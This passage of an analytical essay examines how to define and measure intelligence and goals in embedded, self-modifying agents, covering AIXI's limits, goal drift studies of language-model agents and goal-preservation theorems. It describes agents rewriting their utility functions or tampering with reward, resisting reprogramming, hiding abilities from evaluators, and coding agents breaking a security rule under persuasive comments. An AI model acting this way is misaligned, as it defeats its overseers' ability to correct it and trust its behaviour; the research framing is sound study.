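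A more serious problem is that the measure may reward mere durability. In the Game of Life, a block of four live cells in an otherwise empty grid never changes. If that block is the heart, it gets a perfect score without doing anything. Some critics complain that the framework is so general that it loses the essence of agency, which is dealing with inputs and outputs. Orseau replied, in his interview with MIRI, that requiring inputs and outputs doesn't exclude stones either, since a stone can be described as ignoring every input and always giving the same output. He added that a real AI system might split itself across so many machines that nobody could identify it as a single entity. This is a good defence of the framework as a description of the world, but it doesn't explain why a pattern that does nothing should get a high score for intelligence. The evaluator can avoid the problem by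 choosing a utility function that requires more than survival, such as solving many unfamiliar problems. But then the score measures intelligence mostly because of that choice, which the equation doesn't specify. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) think that the space-time-embedded version probably captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

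An environment that can read an agent's code can discriminate against that agent. For any program, Orseau and Ring can describe an environment that always gives that program a reward of 0 and every other program a reward of 1. Adding an unused line to the program would change its reward from 0 to 1. So no embedded agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. Legg and Hutter's environments can't discriminate in this way because they respond only to what the agent does.

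This weakens the idea of a universally best agent more than it weakens the score, because the score is an average over environments. If ρ favours simple environments, one that targets a particular program has very little weight, because its description has to include that program. For a 1,000-bit program, that weight is roughly 2^(−1000). But Orseau expects future AI systems to face a huge number of attempts to modify them, and an accurate ρ would have to include attackers who single out one system.

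Whether the score still covers the "wide range of environments" in the standard definition depends on ρ. Orseau and Ring prefer a mixture of all computable worlds, biased by what people know about this one, but they also allow an accurate model of a single world. The broad mixture gives a general score, but one that mostly measures performance in worlds where nobody will ever use the agent. Modeling only the world where the agent will be used avoids that problem, but a program can then do well because its makers prepared it for that world, much as Deep Blue's makers prepared it for chess. Chollet would say that such a score measures the makers' knowledge.

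Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make a related objection in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what theorists don't understand about agents inside their environments. They say that Orseau and Ring define an agent's intelligence through a sort of superintelligent designer, who surveys reality from outside and picks an agent to put into it. An agent inside the world can't do that. This is a strong objection if the definition is meant to explain how an embedded agent should reason. It matters less if the definition is only meant to rank agents, since evaluators routinely know things about a test that the candidate doesn't. But to compute the ranking, an evaluator would have to survey reality from outside as the designer does, which no evaluator can do.

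### Why AIXI fails inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant describe two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. His mind is large enough to model every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain because nothing in the game can affect it. AIXI is an agent like Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no clear input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can think about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

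These differences complicate one another. For instance, a world much larger than Emmy might contain a copy of her, and she would then have to decide whether her choice controls one body or two. The answer depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

AIXI also loses the basis for its learning. The known guarantees about how well it acts assume that the true environment is on its list of computable environments. But AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains AIXI isn't on the list. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory can define intelligence only by making the agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. This is a different objection from saying that nobody can run AIXI, which is true of many useful idealisations.

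Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, devised a trading game to show what goes wrong. A robot has cargo worth $1, and its trading partner has cargo worth $100. The partner can read the robot's program and will trade only if the program visibly commits the robot to dropping its cargo on the next turn and doing nothing else. A short program written for the purpose wins the $100, but a robot that runs a computable version of AIXI never does, however long it trains, because AIXI chooses only its moves, not its code. Any agent that can rewrite its program in the required form can win, so the game isn't rigged against AIXI in particular.

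Legg and Hutter's formula fails in the same game. Two programs can have the same policy, meaning they would make the same move after every possible history, but a partner who reads them may trade with one and refuse the other. The policy then no longer determines the expected reward, so the formula has no definite value to use. This suggests that universal intelligence is the wrong measure for any system that could fare differently if its program were replaced with another that has the same policy. Orseau and Ring's measure can still give the two programs different scores because it evaluates the program itself.

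*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes and criticises Soares's second example, which is about heat. A box contains ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent could crack the box and take all ten, but only with a very long computation, and the box destroys its contents if it detects that the agent is getting hot. Soares argues that AIXI can't handle this because it has no notion that its thinking runs on hardware. Wyeth finds the example unconvincing. A program that approximates AIXI will learn from experience that some computations are followed by heat, provided it controls which ones it runs. If it doesn't, the game is unfair to it.

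Wyeth suggests a better example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions and doesn't try to predict them, so an AIXI-like robot would go back into these rooms each time with a plan to behave properly, and would never learn to avoid them.

Damage to memory alone can make AIXI suboptimal. AIXI is deterministic, and within the standard framework no other agent beats it on average. Orseau told MIRI that deterministic policies are no longer always optimal once the environment can change the agent's memory. For example, an agent might have to turn left at one junction and right at the next, when the junctions look identical and its memory is wiped in between. A deterministic agent makes the same turn twice and always fails, while an agent that tosses a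 coin at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time.

The standard framework is still useful for physical machines. Orseau notes that an ordinary agent can predict that a falling anvil will crush its sensors and arms, as long as those parts count as part of the environment. He considers the framework quite safe if nothing, including heat, drugs, age and hackers, can affect the part that does the thinking.

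### Agents that predict themselves

An obvious fix is to let AIXI predict its own actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter study this variant, which they call *joint AIXI*. It has a single set of beliefs about the whole sequence of actions and percepts, whereas ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only the percepts.

The change can make learning worse. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which each percept repeats the agent's last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's beliefs never become reliably certain of this rule, and the probability they give to the whole series of correct percepts shrinks towards zero. For example, if a predictor keeps returning to 90% confidence in the right answer, then after 50 such steps the probability it has given to being right every time is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Ordinary AIXI does better,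 because the probability it gives to the correct series never falls below some fixed positive number.

Rescaling the universal prior's probabilities recovers part of what was lost. Its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs behind it stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter show that if joint AIXI rescales them to add up to 1, its predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They expect that this result won't extend to environments with chance events, but this hasn't been proved.

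The negative result is also limited, because it holds for a worst-case sequence of actions that joint AIXI might never choose. Wyeth and Hutter have therefore shown that a guarantee fails, but not that the agent would behave badly in any ordinary environment.

Wyeth and Hutter see more promise in *reflective oracles*, which researchers at MIRI developed earlier. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that use the oracle themselves. Where a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. With this oracle, theorists can build a version of AIXI that includes itself among its hypotheses. This version still has unlimited computing power, though, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat its own improvement.

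Wyeth uses a reflective oracle to deal with the radiation. His agent chooses only its present action and predicts its later ones, so it can learn that it misbehaves in certain rooms. But it may not trust itself. In one of his examples, an agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island. It has never jumped into the water, so it can't be sure that it would swim and not choose to sink, and it may stay where it is forever. An agent that assumed control over its future actions would jump, but it would also walk back into the irradiated room. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but he has since marked the theorem as broken.

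*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Google and several universities, is the most developed reply. It replaces hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about *universes*, each of which describes the agent and its environment together. The agent then updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, using both its actions and its observations as evidence.

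For this to work, the agent's hypotheses must include the true universe, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This is hard to meet because adding the agent's policy to the list of hypotheses changes the agent's predictions, and so its policy, which may then no longer be on the list. Meulemans and colleagues need a list that already contains the agents that reason with it. They build one with reflective oracles and another with their own *reflective universal inductor*. They prove that with a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the truth even if the world keeps changing.

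These agents can also treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. When two copies of a program must each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it, each can reason that its copy will probably make the same choice. Both may then cooperate, even though betrayal is the rational choice in standard game theory.

But such an agent can get stuck in a belief that it never tests. It might take any change in its usual behaviour as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards, and so never change. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of starting beliefs makes that policy look best. An evaluator who used this ideal agent as a yardstick would therefore have to choose its starting beliefs carefully.

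Meulemans and colleagues also state that they don't consider policies that the agent or its environment modifies, which is the case Orseau and Ring began with. Their theory explains how an agent can predict itself as part of the world, but not how to score an agent that its environment has rewritten. Orseau and Ring's measure can score the cleaning robot after radiation has changed its program, provided the evaluator can say what the robot was supposed to achieve.

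## Identifying the goal and telling whether it has changed

Suppose the cleaning robot stops cleaning one room. Its goal may have changed, or its arm may no longer reach the debris there. Or perhaps its goal was always to clear the site without damaging itself, and it has only now learned that the room is dangerous. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator first has to identify the robot's original goal. They can look for it in the designer's instructions, the robot's behaviour or its internal states.

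### The stated goal and the inferred goal

The stated goal is the easiest to use, because the evaluator can write it down before the test and anyone can check the score. But it describes what somebody wanted from the system, which the system may never have pursued. It can also go out of date. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions, with users who revise their requests partway through a task. The agents' scores fell much further than in control conversations with the same number of turns. This was partly because agents held on to the old request, but in one group of tasks they often accepted the new value and then put it in the wrong place. An evaluator who used the original request would have marked down even an agent that made no mistakes.

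The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed inferring goals from behaviour. His *intentional stance* means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever that helps predict what it will do. People who play against a chess program do this when they expect it to protect its queen, though they know nothing about its code. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) points out that on Dennett's view several attributions can be equally valid, as long as each predicts well.

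*Inverse reinforcement learning* turns this idea into an algorithm that searches for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be optimal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise its limits in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The classical methods assume that the agent never makes mistakes. Later methods allow for mistakes but need an accurate model of how the agent makes them. In principle, an observer who can design the agent's environments can identify its goal by experiment, provided the agent optimises perfectly. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions.

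### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

A mouse that always runs to the right, where the cheese is, may want cheese, or any food, or the warm wall at that end. If the cheese is moved to the left and the mouse follows it, as in the causal test for agents, that rules out the wall but not "any food". Each experiment removes some candidate goals, but there are always others that fit every result so far, such as "cheese until next Tuesday". A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every route equally good.

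Behaviour also depends on what the agent believes and what it can do. A mouse that runs away from the cheese may want it but be unable to smell where it is. A system may also follow its instructions for reasons of its own, for instance because it is being tested, and later stop.

Arghal and colleagues encountered a mild case of this ambiguity when they asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, to reach a goal square on a grid. In some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. This behavior could reflect a minor second goal of collecting keys, or a single goal of reaching the square and a false belief that the key would help. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, which is compatible with either explanation.

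### Looking inside

They therefore also examined the model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to infer from these numbers how the model represented each square's contents. The resulting map was right for about 70% of squares, and on average it placed the goal less than two steps from its true position.

On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. If the model was acting on that inaccurate map, these mistakes don't show that it lacked a goal. But some of the agreement must be luck, since in an open grid two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square. In maze-like grids, where chance agreement is less likely, the share was only 37%.

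The probe also shows only the location the model assigns to the goal square, not that the model is trying to get there. Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's moves by editing its activations, and succeeded only when they edited every layer at once. They treat the causal link between the map and the moves as an open question.

### The redescription argument

Even someone who knew what a system would do after every possible history couldn't deduce its goal from that. Everitt and colleagues show why in a remark about agents that choose their own utility functions. Take any policy π and define this utility function:

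u_π(history) = 1 if the last action is the one π would have chosen, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum. So π is optimal for u_π, whatever π happens to be. Everitt and colleagues use this to show that an agent able to change only its utility function can still bring about any change of policy. It also supports an argument that no system ever changes its goal:

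1. A single policy describes everything a system does, both before and after it rewrites itself.
2. Every policy is optimal for some utility function.
3. So there is one utility function that the system has served perfectly from its first step to its last.
4. That function never changed, so the system's goal never changed either.

According to this argument, the chess player that typed the command to replace its utility function was loyal throughout. Its goal was always to play chess until it found the bug and then to guard its new utility function. (If radiation rewrites the system, the first step works only if the history also records the damage to its memory.)

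The argument formally saves the standard definition of intelligence by ensuring that there is always a fixed goal, as the definition requires. But it also makes the definition useless, because every system achieves its own u_π perfectly, including a chess champion, a player who resigns every game, and a stone. Nothing could count as failing or as changing one's mind. u_π also doesn't help predict the system, since writing it down requires already knowing π.

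The last step wrongly assumes that any utility function the system maximises is its goal. An evaluator can reject this assumption by restricting what counts as a goal. Banning all goals that mention the agent's own actions would exclude u_π, but also useful goals, such as winning without tampering with the scoreboard. A better restriction is to require that the goal describe the behaviour more briefly than a list of the actions would.

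Suppose a player makes 1,000 chess moves, each chosen from about 32 legal options. Recording each move takes 5 bits, so the full list takes 5,000. Suppose also that the goal "win the game" takes 100 bits to state and correctly predicts 800 of the moves. The evaluator then needs about 720 bits to mark which predictions are wrong and 1,000 bits to list the 200 actual moves. Including the statement of the goal, the total is about 1,820 bits. (These figures are invented and assume a shared method for working out good moves.) Attributing the goal therefore shortens the description by more than 3,000 bits. Attributing u_π doesn't shorten it, because u_π contains the whole policy. A stone has no goal on this test either, because attributing one wouldn't give a shorter description than "it does nothing".

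The other useful restriction is that a goal should predict behaviour the evaluator hasn't seen yet. Suppose "win the game" predicts 80% of a player's moves up to the rewrite and almost none afterwards, while "keep people away from the utility function" predicts what the player does next. The evaluator then has good reason to say that the goal has changed.

These restrictions don't settle every case. "Win until the bug turns up, then guard the utility function" is nearly as short as the two goals stated separately, and it fits the same record. Preparation can distinguish the two descriptions, because a player that had the combined goal all along and could plan ahead would probably have done something during the chess games to make the guarding easier. If it had the chance and did nothing, a change of goal is the better explanation. If it never had the chance, the two descriptions make the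 same predictions, and choosing between them is a matter of convention. The comparison also depends on the language used to measure length, just as Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the choice of reference machine.

### Separating aim from ability

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the 2024 paper that criticised causal tests for agents, scores how goal-directed a system is towards a utility function solely by how well its choices can be predicted by assuming that it is maximising that function. A system that is trying hard but isn't very good at the task therefore gets a low score. If the score falls, the system could have a new goal or could have become less capable.

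Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability:

goal-directedness = (achieved − baseline) / (predicted − baseline)

"Achieved" is the system's average performance on a task, "baseline" is what random actions would achieve, and "predicted" is what the system would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the system performs as well as its abilities allow, which may still be poorly.

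The researchers estimate the predicted performance by splitting a task into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers add its errors from that test to the true heights in the tower task and work out which two blocks the model would then have picked. They repeat this 10,000 times and average the heights of the resulting towers.

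They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, on four tasks with three to five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but its performance was still far below what was predicted.

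To see how the measure could help an evaluator after a redesign, suppose random actions score 0.2 and a system's abilities predict a score of 0.8.

| Test | Achieved | Predicted | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 |
| After, with the same abilities | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25 |
| After, with reduced abilities | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 / 0.15 = 1.00 |

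After the redesign, the system's performance falls to 0.35 in both cases. If it can still do all the parts of the task, its goal-directedness drops to 0.25, which suggests that its aim has changed. If it has also become worse at the parts, its goal-directedness rises to 1, which suggests that it is still trying to do the task but has lost some of its ability.

But a system that no longer cares about towers may not bother to measure blocks carefully in the separate test either. Its predicted performance would fall too, and the evaluator would mistake a new aim for lost ability. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks take less motivation than large ones, and their results support this for the models they tested. The assumption is riskier for a system that has some reason to hide what it can do. The measure is also least reliable when ability has collapsed. An error of 0.05 in the achieved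 score changes the result by 0.08 when the predicted score is 0.8, but by 0.33 when the predicted score is 0.35.

Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once may be putting little effort into the towers because it is trying hard to save time. A low score therefore shows that the system isn't fully pursuing the stated goal, but not what it is pursuing instead.

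### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that researchers instead measure how well a formal model fits a system. Much of their case is about how finely to describe a goal. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Someone can always add one more condition to the description of a goal, and the two versions are hard to tell apart.

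They also object to measures that treat everything except the agent as a passive environment. If two mice are after the same cheese and one turns away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Its best move depends on what the first mouse expects it to do, and so on. Before calculating anything, researchers have to assume that the mice are cooperating or competing, and even then the calculation quickly becomes too large.

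They think looking inside the system doesn't help, because different systems can realise the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence against the work of Arghal and colleagues, who studied the activations of a single network and didn't compare the weights of many.

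The objection about description is correct, and it resembles the claim that agency depends on the observer's frame. But it is less of a problem for telling whether a goal has changed than for identifying exactly what the goal is. If a mouse used to run towards every kind of cheese and now ignores all of them, an evaluator can report a change without deciding whether the mouse wanted cheese or food. They need to use the same candidate goals and the same tests on both occasions. The measurement depends on a model, but it isn't just a matter of opinion, because someone else who uses the same goals and tests will get about the same result, and that result can turn out to predict the mouse's behaviour badly. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using such measures as practical tools, if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

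There is also some evidence that the measure reflects something about the models themselves. Everitt and colleagues found that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, although all four involved stacking blocks.

This reply works only for changes that the tests can reveal. If the mouse goes from wanting any cheese to wanting only mozzarella, an evaluator who only ever offers mozzarella won't notice.

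### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test language-model agents for *goal drift*, a departure from their instructions over long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then used news articles and emails to press it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right shares when left alone and 60% under pressure would have a drift score of 0.2. All four models drifted to some degree. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when simply told to maximise profit, and more forceful instructions reduced the drift considerably.

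Arike and colleagues adopt the intentional stance and make no claims about what goes on inside the models. One of their experiments suggests that a high drift score needn't mean a new goal. When they replaced an agent's earlier messages with random strings, its later drift score rose with the number of strings. Random strings contain no rival goal, so the agent was probably just continuing the pattern. Padding the conversation to the same length with one repeated token had much less effect. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

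Newer models did much better on the same test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in any of them under pressure alone. But when they took over a fund from an older model that had already drifted, several continued its behaviour. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the experiments. In one version, models that took over put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told the models to use the whole budget. In a related test, however, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once the instructions said that the budget included shares it already held, so a vague instruction seems to have caused its drift.

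In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on pursuing the old goal. The researchers can't say whether these models failed to detect the change or detected it and kept the old goal anyway. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched to the new goal, which makes it somewhat more likely that the standard version missed the change.

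Reversing a system's instructions gives better evidence of its goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with a rule that favoured one value over another and code comments that argued against the rule. In one case the rule required the agents to write passwords directly into the program, which is convenient but insecure. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke this rule more often as the comments accumulated. When the rule instead forbade writing in passwords and the comments argued for doing so, both models mostly obeyed the rule. Following either rule takes about the same skill, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for the difference.

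The agents' goal may not have changed. They may have had the goal "follow instructions unless someone points out a security risk" from the start, which is short and predicts both results. If so, the comments showed that the stated goal had never been the whole goal. Saebo and colleagues also found violations without any hostile comments, but a second check for deliberate violations didn't confirm them, so they may have been mistakes.

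An agent can also keep the right goal but give up on it too soon. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items. The agents could handle the individual steps and completed many of the tasks that asked for 50 items, but they completed only 3 of 9 in each condition when the number was 100. This would count as low goal-directedness on Everitt and colleagues' measure, even though the agents had no apparent competing goal.

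*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers still have no general criterion for goal drift. An agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence reports is adapting, while one that works towards a misreading of its orders has drifted. The two can look the same from outside. One way to tell them apart would be to tell the agent that the new reports were false. If it was adapting, it should return to its earlier priorities.

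## Predicting whether an agent will keep its goal

Telling an agent that its reports were false can help only after its behaviour has changed. Knowing beforehand whether a system that can rewrite its goal will do so would be more useful. If capable agents never rewrite their goals, the standard definition still applies to agents that modify themselves, because an evaluator can identify the goal once and score every later version against it. The goal would also be constant in a more useful sense than in the redescription argument, which assigns every system a constant goal whatever it does.

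### The argument for goal preservation

The best-known reason to expect an agent to keep its goal comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent chooses actions by how well they serve its present goal. Changing the goal is also an action, and its main effect is that the agent will later work towards something else. The agent would then usually achieve less of its present goal than if it had kept it, so it rejects the change. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that someone wants to reprogram to play checkers as well. The robot would resist because it would play less chess after the change.

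Omohundro calls goal preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He also expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, because a system that values both chess and checkers has to weigh one against the other whenever it acts (Self-Aware Systems, *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). This slightly complicates the argument for goal preservation. If the system has never settled how many games of checkers are worth one game of chess, it is hard to say whether settling this clarifies its goal or changes it.

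In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) turned the argument into a proof. In his model, the agent picks the combination of an action and a policy for the next step that has the highest expected utility. A *discount factor*, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. Hibbard shows in Proposition 4 that such an agent never changes its policy if the discount factor is constant, the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and the agent switches only for a strict improvement.

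The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that switching to a new policy were strictly better than keeping the old one. Then the new policy would do strictly better after at least one possible observation. But after that observation, the old policy would choose the best available action and next policy, including any that the new policy could choose. So the new policy can't do better.

Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its predictions without changing its policy, because his framework already has the agent look back at its history to improve them.

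The condition about strict improvement matters more than it seems to. Everitt and colleagues point out in their 2016 paper on self-modification that Hibbard proves only that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself, and that his result holds even for an agent that doesn't account for the effects of rewriting itself. Such an agent values rewriting itself and carrying on equally, and it carries on only because of the tie-breaking rule.

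### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues wanted a result that doesn't depend on ties. For agents that rewrite their policy and for agents that rewrite their utility function, they compare three *value functions*, which are formulas for how much utility an agent expects from an action. All three have the same form, where γ is the discount factor and E means the expected value:

value = E[u(this step) + γ × u(next step) + γ² × u(the step after) + …]

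They differ in which utility function supplies u and in how the agent predicts its own later actions.

- **Hedonistic.** The agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- **Ignorant.** The agent scores the future with its present utility function, and predicts its later actions as if it would still be following its present policy.
- **Realistic.** The agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts that the rewritten policy will choose its later actions.

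Take the chess player that can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the agent earns 0.6 per step by playing chess. It can send the command along with its next move, which still earns 0.6. From the next step on, it no longer has any reason to play well and earns only 0.1 per step by the original function. (The numbers are invented.)

| Value function | Value with the rewrite | Value without the rewrite | What the agent does |
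|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 | 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.5 | 6 | Keeps its goal |

The designers wanted chess, so by their measure the rewrite reduces the total from 6 to 1.5, whichever formula the agent uses. Only the realistic agent predicts this loss. The hedonistic agent expects to gain 4, and the ignorant agent expects no change.

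Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each type. In Theorem 14, they show that a hedonistic agent's optimal choice is always to switch to the utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. Utility can't exceed 1 at any step, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and switching achieves that value. The switch is still optimal if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave afterwards, because its new function will assign a utility of 1 to any behaviour. Everitt and colleagues worry most about this type, since in the worst case it would care only about surviving to keep receiving maximum utility.

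Theorem 15 concerns the ignorant agent. If two policies differ only in the rewrite they make at one moment, the agent predicts the same later actions for both and scores them with the same function, so both have the same value. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore rewrite itself into something useless at any time, or may never do so.

By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the first utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the present policy is optimal and could adopt a successor that would play badly after some possible reply from the opponent. Every reply has positive probability, so adopting this successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the first policy, and an optimal policy would not choose it. Any successor it does adopt must therefore act optimally at the next step, and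 the same reasoning applies to that successor's own choice.

A realistic agent can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster. It could also replace its utility function with one that rewards exactly the moves it would have made anyway. An evaluator could then detect the new goal by reading the code, but not by watching the games.

### What the theorems leave open

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. They measure performance by the first utility function, given how the agent will really behave, and the realistic value function is a formula for the same quantity. The theorem still shows that Omohundro's argument requires the agent to foresee how a rewrite will change its behaviour and to judge the result by its present goal. An evaluator can therefore use the theorem only if they know the system calculates this way. That may be possible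 for a program whose designers wrote the value function, but it is much harder for a trained neural network, because no one wrote down how it values the future.

The theorem also covers only the histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. A chess program could adopt a successor that plays perfectly except after one terrible opening move, which neither of them would ever make. This is normally harmless, but if a technician makes that move for the program, the successor may do anything. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply when an evaluator tests a system by putting it into situations it would never have reached by itself.

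An agent can also keep its utility function without keeping the goal its designers intended. The chess player's first utility function returns the last reward the agent received. Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports high rewards for lost games. The agent would then keep its utility function but no longer play chess in any useful sense.

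Both proofs also assume that the world doesn't respond to the rewrite itself. Omohundro's own exceptions violate this assumption. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* suggests that a very poor system might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals, and that a defeated military system would rather accept a partly changed goal than be destroyed. Suppose someone will switch off the chess player after this step unless it accepts a function under which it spends half its time on checkers. If it refuses, it gets 0.6 and then nothing. If it accepts and earns 0.3 per step from chess afterwards, it gets 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.3, so a realistic agent accepts. Omohundro's reasoning therefore supports only the narrower prediction that a capable agent keeps its goal as long as nobody makes it worth changing.

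Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each rewrite would do and always chooses the best option. Later researchers have examined what happens without these assumptions.

### Agents that make small mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replace the perfect agent with one whose choices may fall short of the best option by up to a small amount ε. They didn't run simulations. They calculated the worst that could happen. By step t, the policy that the agent has rewritten itself into may be losing as much as

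min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

of the utility still available from that step on. The second term is simply everything there is to lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at step 1, about 0.29 at step 11, about 1 at step 23 and the full 10 at step 45.

The loss can grow like this because discounting makes a distant loss look small. Suppose a program plays perfectly for 44 steps and then earns nothing forever. Judged from the start, the loss is only 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, so an agent that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 may adopt the program. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself would face the decision again at step 45, see that it was about to lose 10, and choose differently, because Tětek and colleagues assume that such an agent's error stays within ε in every situation. The agent that rewrote itself can't reconsider, because the program it adopted now makes the decision.

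A large loss can also fall within the tolerance if it is unlikely enough. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, a signal appears at the first step with a probability of 1%. The agent could adopt a successor that works perfectly unless it sees the signal, in which case it earns nothing from the next step on. The loss after the signal is 9, but the expected loss is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, which is again within the tolerance. Even a long series of tests may never produce the signal.

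Tětek and colleagues find no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals or beliefs. If an agent's utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step and γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. If its predictions are off by at most 1%, it loses at most about 1.65 out of a possible 10. The loss from being too impatient also has a constant limit. All of these agents act optimally given their own goals and beliefs, so Theorem 16 applies to them, and they preserve their slightly wrong goals and beliefs.

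(Tětek and colleagues add that Theorem 16 is true only "almost surely", meaning that there may be exceptions with probability zero. This seems to make no difference here. Both papers assume that every percept has a positive probability, so no finite history could be an exception.)

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any rewrite at any time, and they leave out human operators who could correct it. An agent that knew it was prone to mistakes might also be more reluctant to rewrite itself, although its reasoning about its mistakes would be subject to the same errors. The possible loss also takes longer to reach its maximum when the agent is more patient (689 steps with γ = 0.99, compared with 45 with γ = 0.9). Still, an evaluator can't safely identify the goal once and then rely on it, because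 even an agent that starts out almost perfectly rational may not be serving its original goal much later.

### Whisky and gold

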